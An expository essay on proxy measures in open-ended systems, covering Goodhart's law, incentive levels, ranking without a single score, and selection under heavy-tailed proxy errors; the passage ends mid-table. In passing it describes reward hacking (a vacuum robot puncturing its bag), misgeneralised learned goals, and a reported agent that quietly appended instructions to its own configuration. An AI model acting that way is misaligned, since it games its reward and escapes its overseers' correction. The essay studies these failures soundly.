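# Proxy measures of success in open-ended systems

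## Targets, proxies and levels of incentive

A proxy measure is an observable quantity that stands in for something harder to observe. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare and citation counts for good research. An open-ended system keeps producing new agents, designs or strategies without a fixed end point. Biological evolution is the model for most artificial open-ended systems, and science, technology and markets are also open-ended. In Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991), self-copying programs evolved in a shared computer memory, producing parasites and then parasites of those parasites. People who build or run such systems usually want something from them that they cannot score directly, so they reward a simpler proxy. The problem is to determine when rewarding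 the proxy also produces what they want.

Human desire is the usual example. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, and people's ancestors evolved hunger, which made them take in energy, and sexual desire, which led to children. Both desires persist in modern conditions, where they serve survival and reproduction less well. In rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, as Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give the example of easy weight gain, which once stored energy for an uncertain future and now does harm. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory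 and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, takes the low fertility of modern societies as a sign that culture can work against genetic fitness.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman use the case to introduce three levels of incentive. The top level is the *ideal objective*, which is whatever the experimenter wants from the search, including the usually unspoken wish that it harm nobody. The middle level is the *explicit incentives*, the pressure that drives the search once someone has written an actual algorithm. The bottom level is the *agent incentives*, which the agents the search produces acquire for themselves if they can learn. Evolution had no designer, so the paper treats it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Survival and reproduction are then the explicit incentive, and hunger and sexual desire are agent incentives.

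Things can go wrong at either step down. Suppose a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt. The robot may discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, in which case the designer has written down the wrong incentive. At the lower step, an agent may learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to solve mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to head for doors or to head for red things. These goals lead to different behaviour in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, but nobody could have distinguished them beforehand from the training scores.

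The bottom level can also be empty, because some systems have no goal of their own. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People designed a bottle cap to keep water in, for example, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything. Most plants have no goal either, since they run on heuristics that natural selection has already chosen. The paper also warns that its comparison with evolution would not survive intense scrutiny, and offers it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The comparison shows that a search can produce agents whose aims differ from the search's own criterion, but not how often this happens.

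These papers have different words for much the same things:

| Plain description | Ecoffet and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | John and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target: what people really want | ideal objective | the programmers' intended goal | goal |
| The proxy: what gets rewarded or selected | explicit incentive | base objective | proxy |
| What the agent itself pursues | agent incentive | mesa-objective | agent-objectives, treated as constraints |

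### Translating a target and guessing at one

Ordinary optimisation keeps the first two levels close together. Someone who wants a program that classifies photographs well can reward it for accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the explicit incentive in such cases as nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective, which is slightly generous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a brief that designers can say precisely what they want when the task is to find the traffic lights in a picture, but cannot express their intentions mathematically for many other tasks. Even a bad translation, such as the one for the vacuum cleaner with the punctured bag, is related to the target, because dirt in the bag has something to do with a clean floor.

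In open-ended search, which aims to keep finding new and useful things and has no final goal state, the link between the explicit incentive and the ideal objective is much weaker. The explicit incentive is a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will yield, among many other products, something that meets the ideal objective. "Survive and reproduce" contains nothing about intelligence, and human intelligence was only one of the many ways evolution found to do it. A search can therefore satisfy its explicit incentive very well and still produce nothing its designer wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. Such a person sets the conditions and then has to wait for the results. The best evidence that "survive and reproduce" can work as an incentive for producing intelligence is one run of evolution on one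 planet.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, arguing that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective. Values enter through the process itself, where designers may encode them wrongly. They argue that this makes the systems harder to predict, because with a fixed reward function one can at least expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour. But a search still needs a rule for which candidates to keep, even if that rule only favours unfamiliar ones. It seems more useful to call this rule an explicit incentive and ask what it leads to than to say that there is none.

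*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also gives a formal test, under which a system is open-ended if an observer finds it both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item that the system produces at time T, after seeing everything up to an earlier time t. The system is novel if, for every t and T, some later time T′ has a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t′ lies between t and T. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because old channels don't help the observer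 predict the next one. Neither condition measures usefulness. The observer's interests enter only through the choice of ℓ, and a system may pass with one observer and fail with another.

### What an agent pursues and what scores it

People use the word "goal" both for the states an agent pursues and for the quantity by which it values them. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes calling the states "target states" and the quantity a "success metric". When a child runs after an ice-cream van, the target state is the child eating ice cream, and the success metric is an internal signal that then registers how good that state was. A target state is the agent's own aim, which may be quite different from the target a designer has in mind. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions, the reward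 function supplies the success metric, and the learned behaviour is directed at the target states.

The post's author later clarified that "success" here means success from the agent's point of view, not that of the person trying to steer it. A separate metric can therefore be applied from outside. The child pursues ice cream and values it by pleasure, but neither represents the outside metric in natural selection, which is the number of surviving descendants. Natural selection produced creatures that have a metric of their own and learn most of what they want, including ice cream, during their lives.

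The outside judgement can reach an agent in two ways. A *reward* changes an agent's behaviour through a signal that the agent learns from or is paid in, such as a bonus or the number that a program receives after a move. *Selection* is any process that keeps or multiplies some candidates over others according to a score, and *fitness* is the score that decides how many copies or descendants a candidate leaves. Selection can change a population even when no member changes its behaviour. Braganza describes a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories compete on the number of papers they publish and successful ones pass on their methods. Careless methods spread through the field even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives. Braganza therefore treats the proxy in a competitive social system as the equivalent of fitness.

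A program that stops learning at release keeps the target states it had after training. One that continues to learn, or that can edit its own instructions, may change them, so a check on the agent only shows its state at the time of the check. Sheth and colleagues express this with a threshold, ε, for acceptable misalignment. An output at one time can fall below ε while a later, more novel output from the same system exceeds it. They relay a report that OpenClaw, a software agent, set up a nightly job that appended new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and that its users noticed the drift two weeks later. A single report about one agent is weak evidence, but it shows how the bottom level can change while the levels above it stay the same.

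### Why people do not reward the target itself

Sometimes the target can't be measured until after a decision has to be made. A scientific journal would like to know whether a finding will replicate before it accepts the paper, but as Braganza notes, that information does not exist yet. Because they face competition, journals and hiring committees can't wait for it, so they use the information they have. John and colleagues add that a perfect proxy in a complex system would require a model that could predict every consequence of every action.

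Limited time and money are a more ordinary obstacle. An examination can contain only so many questions, and a journal can ask only so many reviewers. A city that wants fewer rats cannot count them continuously. Even if it could, it could hardly pay each rat-catcher according to how many rats remained in the city, because each would gain from the others' work and could leave the catching to them.

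Some targets have no agreed definition. Researchers who want a program to keep learning interesting things have to define "interesting", and *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that every simple formula for it has failed. An agent that looks for tasks on which it is still improving can spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. People recognise an interesting task when they see one, but that doesn't help someone write the reward function. Many other fields also have competing definitions of success.

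Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can miss its target. It may cover only some of the features that matter, as a publication count leaves out originality. It may cover all of them with the wrong weights. For example, if the true value is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, one might use x + y. Or it may measure something else that people believe is correlated with the target. Survival as a route to intelligence belongs in this last group, if anywhere, and the designer is betting that the two are correlated.

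Proxies of all kinds tend to become a single number. John and colleagues attribute this to the need to choose between options. A regulator, their term for whichever part of a system gives feedback, has to rank options consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Such a ranking amounts to placing every option on one scale.

### Goodhart's law and the question it leaves open

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, for many years a chief adviser at the Bank of England. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University quotes his wording, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events. The text gives the hypothetical example of a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples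 respond by marrying without rings or having children without marrying.

John and colleagues describe how the French administration in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats in 1902. When the corpses became a nuisance, it paid one cent per tail instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged. Killing wild rats had served both the target, fewer rats, and the proxy, the number of tails handed in. Blocking sewers would also have served the target, but it earned nothing. Breeding rats earned money even though it made the infestation worse. Payment per tail therefore shifted effort towards whatever produced tails most easily.

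From cases like this, John and colleagues infer two conditions for a pressure towards failure. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, through reward or selection, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not depend on the target. They suspect that more complexity makes failure more likely, but say that nobody has tested this rigorously. The pressure does not always lead to failure. School grades can inflate for years and still carry information, and in some animal signals the proxy has a direct causal link to the quality it advertises, so there is little room for faking.

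So the law does not settle when success at a lower level produces success at a higher one. Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders have made foxes tame within about 30 generations, and made dogs out of wolves. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were supposed to solve. The breeders were selecting on tameness, or something very near it, while the toads' success depended on a whole ecology. That difference fits the contrast between a translation and a hypothesis, although a few anecdotes cannot establish it. Even with a fair measure, a search can also stall on a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves.

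### When departing from the incentive is a good thing

Ecoffet and colleagues argue, again from the human case, that a gap between levels is not always a defect. Reason presumably spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people have since used it to question their own desires and to build institutions with other purposes. Anyone who reorganised society strictly to maximise reproduction would see love, justice, creativity and much else that people value as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came about because humans went beyond the explicit incentive of the evolutionary search that produced them.

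Most work on AI safety starts from the opposite worry. In its standard thought experiment, a very capable machine whose only objective is to make paperclips uses up the planet to do so. This relies on the orthogonality thesis, which claims that an agent's ability to pursue a goal places no limit on what the goal is. If the thesis is right, nothing guarantees that an agent which departs from its explicit incentive will depart in a good direction. The human example offers little reassurance, because the people who judge that humanity's departure went well are themselves its products. Judged by reproductive success, birth control might count as a failure.

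Even granting the objection, a match between the explicit incentive and the agent's own incentives is useful only to the extent that the explicit incentive was a good guess at the ideal objective. If it was a poor guess, an agent that follows it faithfully will miss the target, and one that strays may come closer. A designer who sees an agent stray therefore cannot tell from that alone whether to be alarmed. The designer would have to compare the agent's behaviour with the ideal objective, but a proxy was used because that objective is hard to observe.

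## What counts as success when no single measure exists

A hidden target can still have a definite best answer. Hanoi had a definite number of rats, even though nobody could count them. In other cases, even someone with complete information couldn't say which candidate is best, because the results don't determine a ranking.

Suppose three agents play a game against one another. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, so each agent wins half its games on average. If a second copy of C joins, and the two copies each win half their games against each other, the averages of A and B change. B now has two opponents it beats 70% of the time, so its average rises to (30 + 70 + 70)/3, or 56.7%. A has two opponents it beats only 30% of the time, so its average falls to 43.3%.

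| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average with one C | Average with two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% | 43.3% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 56.7% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% (its copy) | 50% | 50% |

None of the original agents has changed. A second copy of B would have put A on top instead. The choice of opponents determines which agent wins, so an agent can only be called best against a particular set of opponents.

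Cycles like this often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft. They can also arise when people vote. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each voter is consistent, yet two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If a designer's target is whatever most people prefer, there may be no best option, because each one may lose to another by majority vote.

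John and colleagues observed that ranking options consistently amounts to placing them all on one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states this precisely. A total order ranks every pair of items without cycles, and any total order on a finite set yields a function U with U(i) > U(j) exactly when i ranks above j. No such function exists if the rankings contain a cycle. The usual rating model, the Bradley–Terry model, nevertheless gives each competitor a score s and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). Elo ratings in chess have the same form. To reproduce the cycle above, A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) shows how much a set of scores leaves out. There are n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities among n competitors,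 but the scores supply only n − 1 free parameters. For 100 competitors, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 parameters.

### Scoring a population instead of an agent

In self-play, a common way to train game-playing programs, each new agent learns to beat the previous one. This produces progress if beating the latest agent also means beating the earlier ones. But if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, training can go from C to B to A and back to C, even though each new agent beats the one before it.

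*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every two-player symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result of a match between agents v and w is f(v) − f(w), where f is a rating function. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out across all agents. The proof weights each agent, so the split also depends on the population. With equal weights, the example of A, B and C is purely cyclic. Doubling C's weight adds a transitive part in which B ranks first.

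Because beating one agent in a cyclic game entails losing to another, the paper scores whole populations. Two populations, P and Q, face each other, and each side decides how often to send out each of its agents. At a Nash equilibrium neither side can do better by changing its own mixture. The relative performance of P against Q is the expected result at that point:

v(P, Q) = Σ p_i q_j φ(i, j)

Here p and q are the equilibrium mixtures, and φ(i, j) can be the probability that i beats j minus one half. If P contains A and B while Q contains only C, P always plays B, and v is 0.2. A population with all three agents should play each of them a third of the time. Adding a second copy of C makes no difference, since the two copies share C's third.

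Enlarging a population never lowers its performance, because the mixture can leave out the new agents. Even in a cyclic game, the search can therefore aim to add agents that beat the current mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues also define "effective diversity", which adds up how strongly the agents in the equilibrium mixture beat one another. Unlike novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being different, it gives no credit to an agent that loses in a new way.

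Their new algorithm trains each agent in the mixture only against the agents it beats or ties with. It ignores weaknesses because training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, and the population loses variety. In two games about dividing limited resources, the algorithm produced stronger populations than self-play and two other methods. The researchers chose both games because they are highly cyclic, and judged the results by their own population measure. When they let self-play keep every agent it had produced instead of only the last, it came closer to the new algorithm in one game. In the other, it slightly beat the two other methods but not the new algorithm. Some of the benefit probably comes just from keeping a population.

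The population score also misses some real differences. If a second trio had the same cycle but each agent beat the next 90% of the time instead of 70%, the two trios would tie at equilibrium in the paper's version of this case, although the second would do better against an opponent who always plays rock. The score also doesn't help someone who needs a single agent, because any agent in the first trio loses 70% of its games to one of the others. And it covers only the agents already found, so an experimenter who had seen just A and B would conclude that A was better.

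### Tasks with incomparable rewards

Even without cycles, an agent's results on different tasks may have no common unit. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world in which DeepMind trained agents on a huge range of games, from finding an object to hide and seek. An agent collects a point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied, so one task may offer hundreds of points and another only a few. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that a plain average would mostly reflect the tasks that offer the most points. The worst score is also a poor guide, because one impossible task would give every agent a zero.

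The team first divided each score by an estimate of the highest attainable score. Nobody knew the true maximum, so they used the score of the best mixture of agents trained so far and raised it as the agents improved. They then sorted each agent's scores from lowest to highest and recorded the 51 values at percentiles 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as high on all 51 and higher on at least one.

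Suppose one agent scores 0.3 on every task, while a specialist scores 1 on 45% of tasks and 0 on the rest. The specialist has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.3. But when the agents are compared on their scores at each of the 51 percentiles from 0 to 50, the steady agent counts as better, because the specialist's score is zero at all of them. If the specialist scored 1 on 60% of tasks instead, its score would be zero up to about the 40th percentile and 1 above that. Neither agent would then count as better, because each would be ahead at some percentiles.

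This preference for breadth is deliberate. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on few tasks, are competent on many, and have broad ability rather than narrow skill, and they say that these goals do not define a total order. The drawback is that an agent gets no credit for excelling at its best tasks. Sorting the scores also discards which task each one came from, so a new agent can count as better even though it is worse at something its predecessor did well.

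The result also depends on the choice of tasks. The team's test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven kinds of co-player and spread the games evenly across degrees of competitiveness. Someone interested mainly in cooperation would want a different set. Because scores are relative to a moving maximum, an unchanged agent will score lower once better agents exist. The final agent earned at least some reward on every evaluation task that humans could solve, which is the kind of breadth the measure was designed to encourage, but it did not necessarily play all of them well.

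### What makes a system open-ended

A designer might stop ranking agents and ask only that the system keep producing interesting things. Hughes and colleagues propose a test of novelty and learnability in which the observer's loss function, ℓ, determines which features count as interesting. In their example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers ignores the fonts and studies the new methods. A student who cared about fonts could apply the same formulas and reach a different verdict.

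Success also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself. An average player would find plenty that was new, but would eventually stop being able to learn from it. For human observers of AdA, a later agent trained in a successor to XLand, novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

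Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority, although their definition admits any observer. They also require the observer to choose the loss function ℓ without any knowledge of the system, so that it cannot be tailored to fit. They respond to the charge of subjectivity by saying that the claim becomes measurable once someone names an observer. They add that reasonable observers might eventually agree if they all approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Those observers would then agree on how predictable something is, but deciding which features are worth predicting would still require a value judgement. In practice, Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people or using a language model as judge, as OMNI does. The value judgement would then come from the chosen raters or from the human writing used to train the model.

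Passing the test also doesn't mean that a system has explored its subject thoroughly. Other researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Other definitions rely on different judgements. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) requires that an agent can keep acquiring useful information to sustain improvement in its performance, so someone has to define performance. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports a definition by Banzhaf and colleagues that starts from a written model of the system. A new instance of a known type is a variation, a new type is an innovation, and a change in the concepts behind the model is a transformation. An open-ended system has to keep producing innovations and transformations. *TerraLingua* (2026) objects that most definitions make researchers choose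 the entities and dimensions of analysis in advance, while novelty in open-ended systems appears along dimensions that nobody could fully anticipate.

A simple program can easily satisfy formal criteria that leave out the observer. One such criterion requires that for every time there is a later time at which the system is more complex. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that a program that lists all strings of symbols in order satisfies this criterion, for a class of complexity measures that includes the length of the shortest description. Requiring novelty to an observer is stricter in this case, because an observer who had worked out the rule could predict every later string.

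Arend Hintze built a working example in "Open-Endedness for the Sake of Open-Endedness" (2019), which Taylor (2020) describes and criticises in "The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)". Hintze's agents start in the middle of a grid and follow a path written in their genome, a string of the symbols "left", "right" and "forward". For each square on its path, an agent earns points in inverse proportion to the number of other agents that crossed it, which rewards unusual routes. The complexity of the genomes, measured by their compressed file size, grew exponentially, as did the differences between separate runs. Hintze claimed that the system met every requirement for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier papers. But it produced only agents walking along ever more complicated paths, and Hintze acknowledged that their behaviour was underwhelming.

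Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity. He has a point, since random strings compress badly and therefore score as highly complex. Taylor thinks the more basic problem is the system itself. He denies that it met his requirements, which he says Hintze misread. Each symbol has one fixed meaning, and the world has no physics that would let agents develop abilities beyond turning and moving. The system can explore the possible paths but can't create a new space of possibilities. Taylor compares it with Tierra, which produced complex and varied programs early on and then stopped innovating. He considers high complexity and continuing innovation separate goals, and thinks a system can reach one without the other.

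### Offspring, persistence and diversity

Biology offers at least three measures of success that seem to need no observer: how many offspring an organism has now, whether its lineage (the organism and all its descendants) persists, and how diverse its descendants become.

Three hypothetical kinds of beetle live on an island where every tenth year brings a drought. The first leaves three surviving offspring per beetle in an ordinary year and none in a drought. The second leaves 1.2 in an ordinary year and 0.5 in a drought, so over ten years its numbers grow by a factor of 1.2⁹ × 0.5, or about 2.6. The third leaves 1.1 and 0.5, and grows by a factor of only about 1.2, but it has spread into several habitats and split into five species. Measured by offspring per beetle, the first is the most successful for nine years, but it goes extinct in the tenth. After the full decade, the second has multiplied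 the most and the third has the most diverse descendants.

The three measures also need different amounts of information. Anyone can count offspring after one season. Measuring persistence requires choosing a date, because all surviving lineages are equal until some die out, and nearly all will be gone by a distant enough date. Measuring diversity requires a way to measure difference, whether by genes, body shape or way of life, so the result again depends on someone's opinion about which differences matter. MODES, a set of measures for artificial evolution, combines persistence with diversity. It disregards lineages that leave no descendants after a chosen number of generations, then measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity in what remains.

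Success now may even conflict with success later. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes a simulation in which a population spread over a grid of 401 × 401 niches for 15,000 generations. Without extinctions, the population filled the available niches and stagnated. Random extinctions wiped out most of the population, which is a failure by any measure of current success. But they may help evolution in the long run, because the lineages that adapt fastest to the empty niches take them over.

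### Comparisons that do not need a single score

The safest comparison is dominance, where one candidate is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. If the true value is αx + βy, a candidate with higher x and y has the higher value for any positive weights α and β, even if nobody knows them. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models, dropping a model only if another has a strictly higher score on every objective. With coding, mathematics and instruction-following as the objectives, three models remained. Choosing among them requires deciding how much each skill matters.

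Dominance becomes rare as the number of measures grows. If k measures were independent, the chance that one of two candidates dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 25% for three measures and 0.2% for ten. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more likely.

Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, and this can be enough to train on. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares groups of eight answers to a programming problem by the tests they pass. In at most about 1% of the groups, the results differed but no answer dominated another. This does not show that most pairs could be ranked, because one ranked pair out of the 28 in a group is enough to keep the group out of that 1%.

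The remaining option is to rank candidates relative to a stated population, and leaderboards for language models show how much the population matters. On Chatbot Arena, visitors submit prompts and vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into one score per model. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who each add whichever new model gets the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialise in the skill most common among the initial prompts and neglected the others. Duplicate prompts had the same effect here as the second copy of C had among opponents. The researchers' alternative computes ratings at the equilibrium of a game between models and prompts and corrects for duplicates, and it kept the skills varied. Real developers have other aims besides their rating, and Liu and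 colleagues say that real data cannot separate those aims.

Actual votes fit a single score better than a pure cycle would. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of near-copies in Chatbot Arena, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The single score therefore predicted the right winner but underestimated its win rate by about four points. Lanctot (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, likewise found that Elo consistently reduced ranking errors in synthetic data and in results from Atari games, despite its known failures in theory. But he measured error against a true ranking, so his result shows how well Elo recovers an existing order and does not address what to do when no such order exists.

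*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming a set of winners for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users. The winners are the agents that receive some weight in an equilibrium like the one Balduzzi and colleagues use. In the basic version, an agent that beats every other receives all the weight and is the only winner. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) keeps ordinary rankings but uses several. One ranking reached 95% coverage at the loosest threshold, but a stricter threshold required five, most of them specific to one language and one criterion, such as creative writing in Portuguese.

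Running several ranking methods on the same results is an easy way to check whether one ranking is enough. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest between language-model agents in situations that mix cooperation with conflict. Across all the entries, a voting rule that counts pairwise victories and a method that treats each match as a separate election ranked different agents first. When the six finalists played one another, every method produced the same top three, though adding a seventh agent could change that.

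## When selecting on a proxy improves the target

Suppose now that a target does exist. Every candidate has a true value, and anyone who could see it could rank them all. The designer sees only a proxy, which equals the true value plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the proxy, G is the target and ξ is the error. In the mildest case, G and ξ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

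On average the winner scores about 3.55, and its expected true value is about 1.77. Only half the apparent gain is real, because the target and the error vary equally and each contributes half of an extreme score. The winner is still much better than a random candidate, whose expected value is 0. Selecting on the target itself would have yielded 2.51, so selecting on the proxy achieves 71% of the possible gain. That fraction is the correlation between proxy and target, and with normal distributions it doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

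| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected target | Expected target if the designer could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

When the proxy is noisier, a smaller share of the winning score reflects the target. If the error had three times the variance of the target, the best of 100 would score 5.02 on the proxy and 1.25 on the target. The gain depends on how the proxy and the target vary together, which the Price equation in the next section expresses for whole populations.

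The proxy does become worse at telling the leading candidates apart. Its correlation with the target is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.38 within the top 10% by proxy, and 0.30 within the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation falls to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. A college that looked only at the students it had admitted might therefore conclude that its entrance test was useless, even though the test had picked good students. In this model, the expected target still rises for as long as the designer keeps searching.

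### Errors with heavy tails

That result depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose a scoring fault adds 20 points to one candidate in 1,000, whatever its true value. A search through 100 candidates usually contains no faulty scores, so the winner's expected target drops only from 1.77 to about 1.6. A search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty score, and when it does, a candidate with a faulty score wins. Overall, the winner's expected target is about 0.97, which is worse than in the search through 100.

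With 100,000 candidates, about 100 have the faulty score and compete with one another, which brings the expected target back to about 1.8. The target recovers only because the fault has a fixed size. If there is always a rarer fault that adds more points, a longer search selects candidates with that fault instead.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare only slowly. One example is a power law, whose probability density falls as x^−β. With β = 3.5, doubling a threshold makes errors above it only about six times rarer. Under a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 standard deviations makes them about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer. When target and error are independent and both standard normal, a proxy score of 6 most likely consists of 3 from each, which is about 8,000 times as likely as 0 from the target and 6 from the error. When the error follows a power law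 and the target does not, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary candidate.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a random candidate is worth 0.5 on average. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the gain from selection levels off. For instance, when the error varies as much as the target, the expected target reaches 0.74 once the designer keeps only the top 28% of candidates, and stricter selection adds nothing. This happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the expected amount by which an error exceeds a threshold, once it has passed it, is the same for every threshold.

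If the error follows a power law, the expected target rises at first and then falls back to 0.5. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's illustration the error has a standard deviation only 1/256 that of the target, which makes the overall correlation greater than 0.9999. Sufficiently strict selection still ends up no better than picking at random. On the way there, the correlation among the selected candidates even becomes negative. A worthless candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold m, and under a power law a larger required error also brings a larger expected excess. The expected proxy score of a selected candidate with true value g is

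m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 10, worthless candidates that pass score 16.7 on average, while the best ones score 16.0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for such cases, which is to keep a fraction no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.9 allows selecting about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of education, health or research come anywhere near that.

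But heavy tails in the target have the opposite effect. Suppose the target and the proxy's error both follow power laws, and the target has the thicker tail. The proxy then becomes more reliable as the designer selects harder, because its correlation with the target among the selected candidates approaches 1. In practice, a designer who can't observe the target can't check whether its tail is thicker.

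### Errors that depend on the target

If a proxy's error is independent of the target, selecting on the proxy does at least as well on average as choosing at random. Candidates with higher true values are at least as likely to pass any threshold, so the average true value of the selected group is at least as high as that of the whole group.

Selecting on a proxy can lower the target, even when both are normally distributed, if the proxy's error is negatively correlated with the target strongly enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error and target are independent. It shows that the expected target under strict selection approaches the threshold multiplied by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the target, b that of the error and c their covariance. The proof assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps the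 multiplier positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the best of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55 but an expected true value of −0.89. This might happen when weaker job applicants exaggerate more. However, such a proxy is negatively correlated with the target even before selection, so a small sample of true values would probably reveal the problem.

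A proxy can be dangerous to select on even when its overall correlation with the target is arbitrarily close to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one whose error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the target, but has a thicker tail for worse candidates. Very bad candidates are rare, but they are the most likely to have enormous errors, so strict selection picks them. As selection gets stricter, the expected target value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

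El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate 100,000 recommendation algorithms that differ in how far they shift their suggestions after each response from a user. Both the proxy and the target measure the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but the proxy underestimates how strongly past content changes the user's taste. Although the two have a correlation of 0.8, the algorithm with the highest proxy score reaches only 986 on the target, while the best algorithm reaches 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this small simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that an ordinary modelling mistake can lead a strongly correlated proxy to select an algorithm that scores far below the best.

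They called Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the proxy further is useless and *strong* when it does harm, and judged this mainly by the correlation among the selected candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi judge by the expected target as well, which gives four outcomes:

| Outcome under ever stricter selection | Correlation among the selected | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
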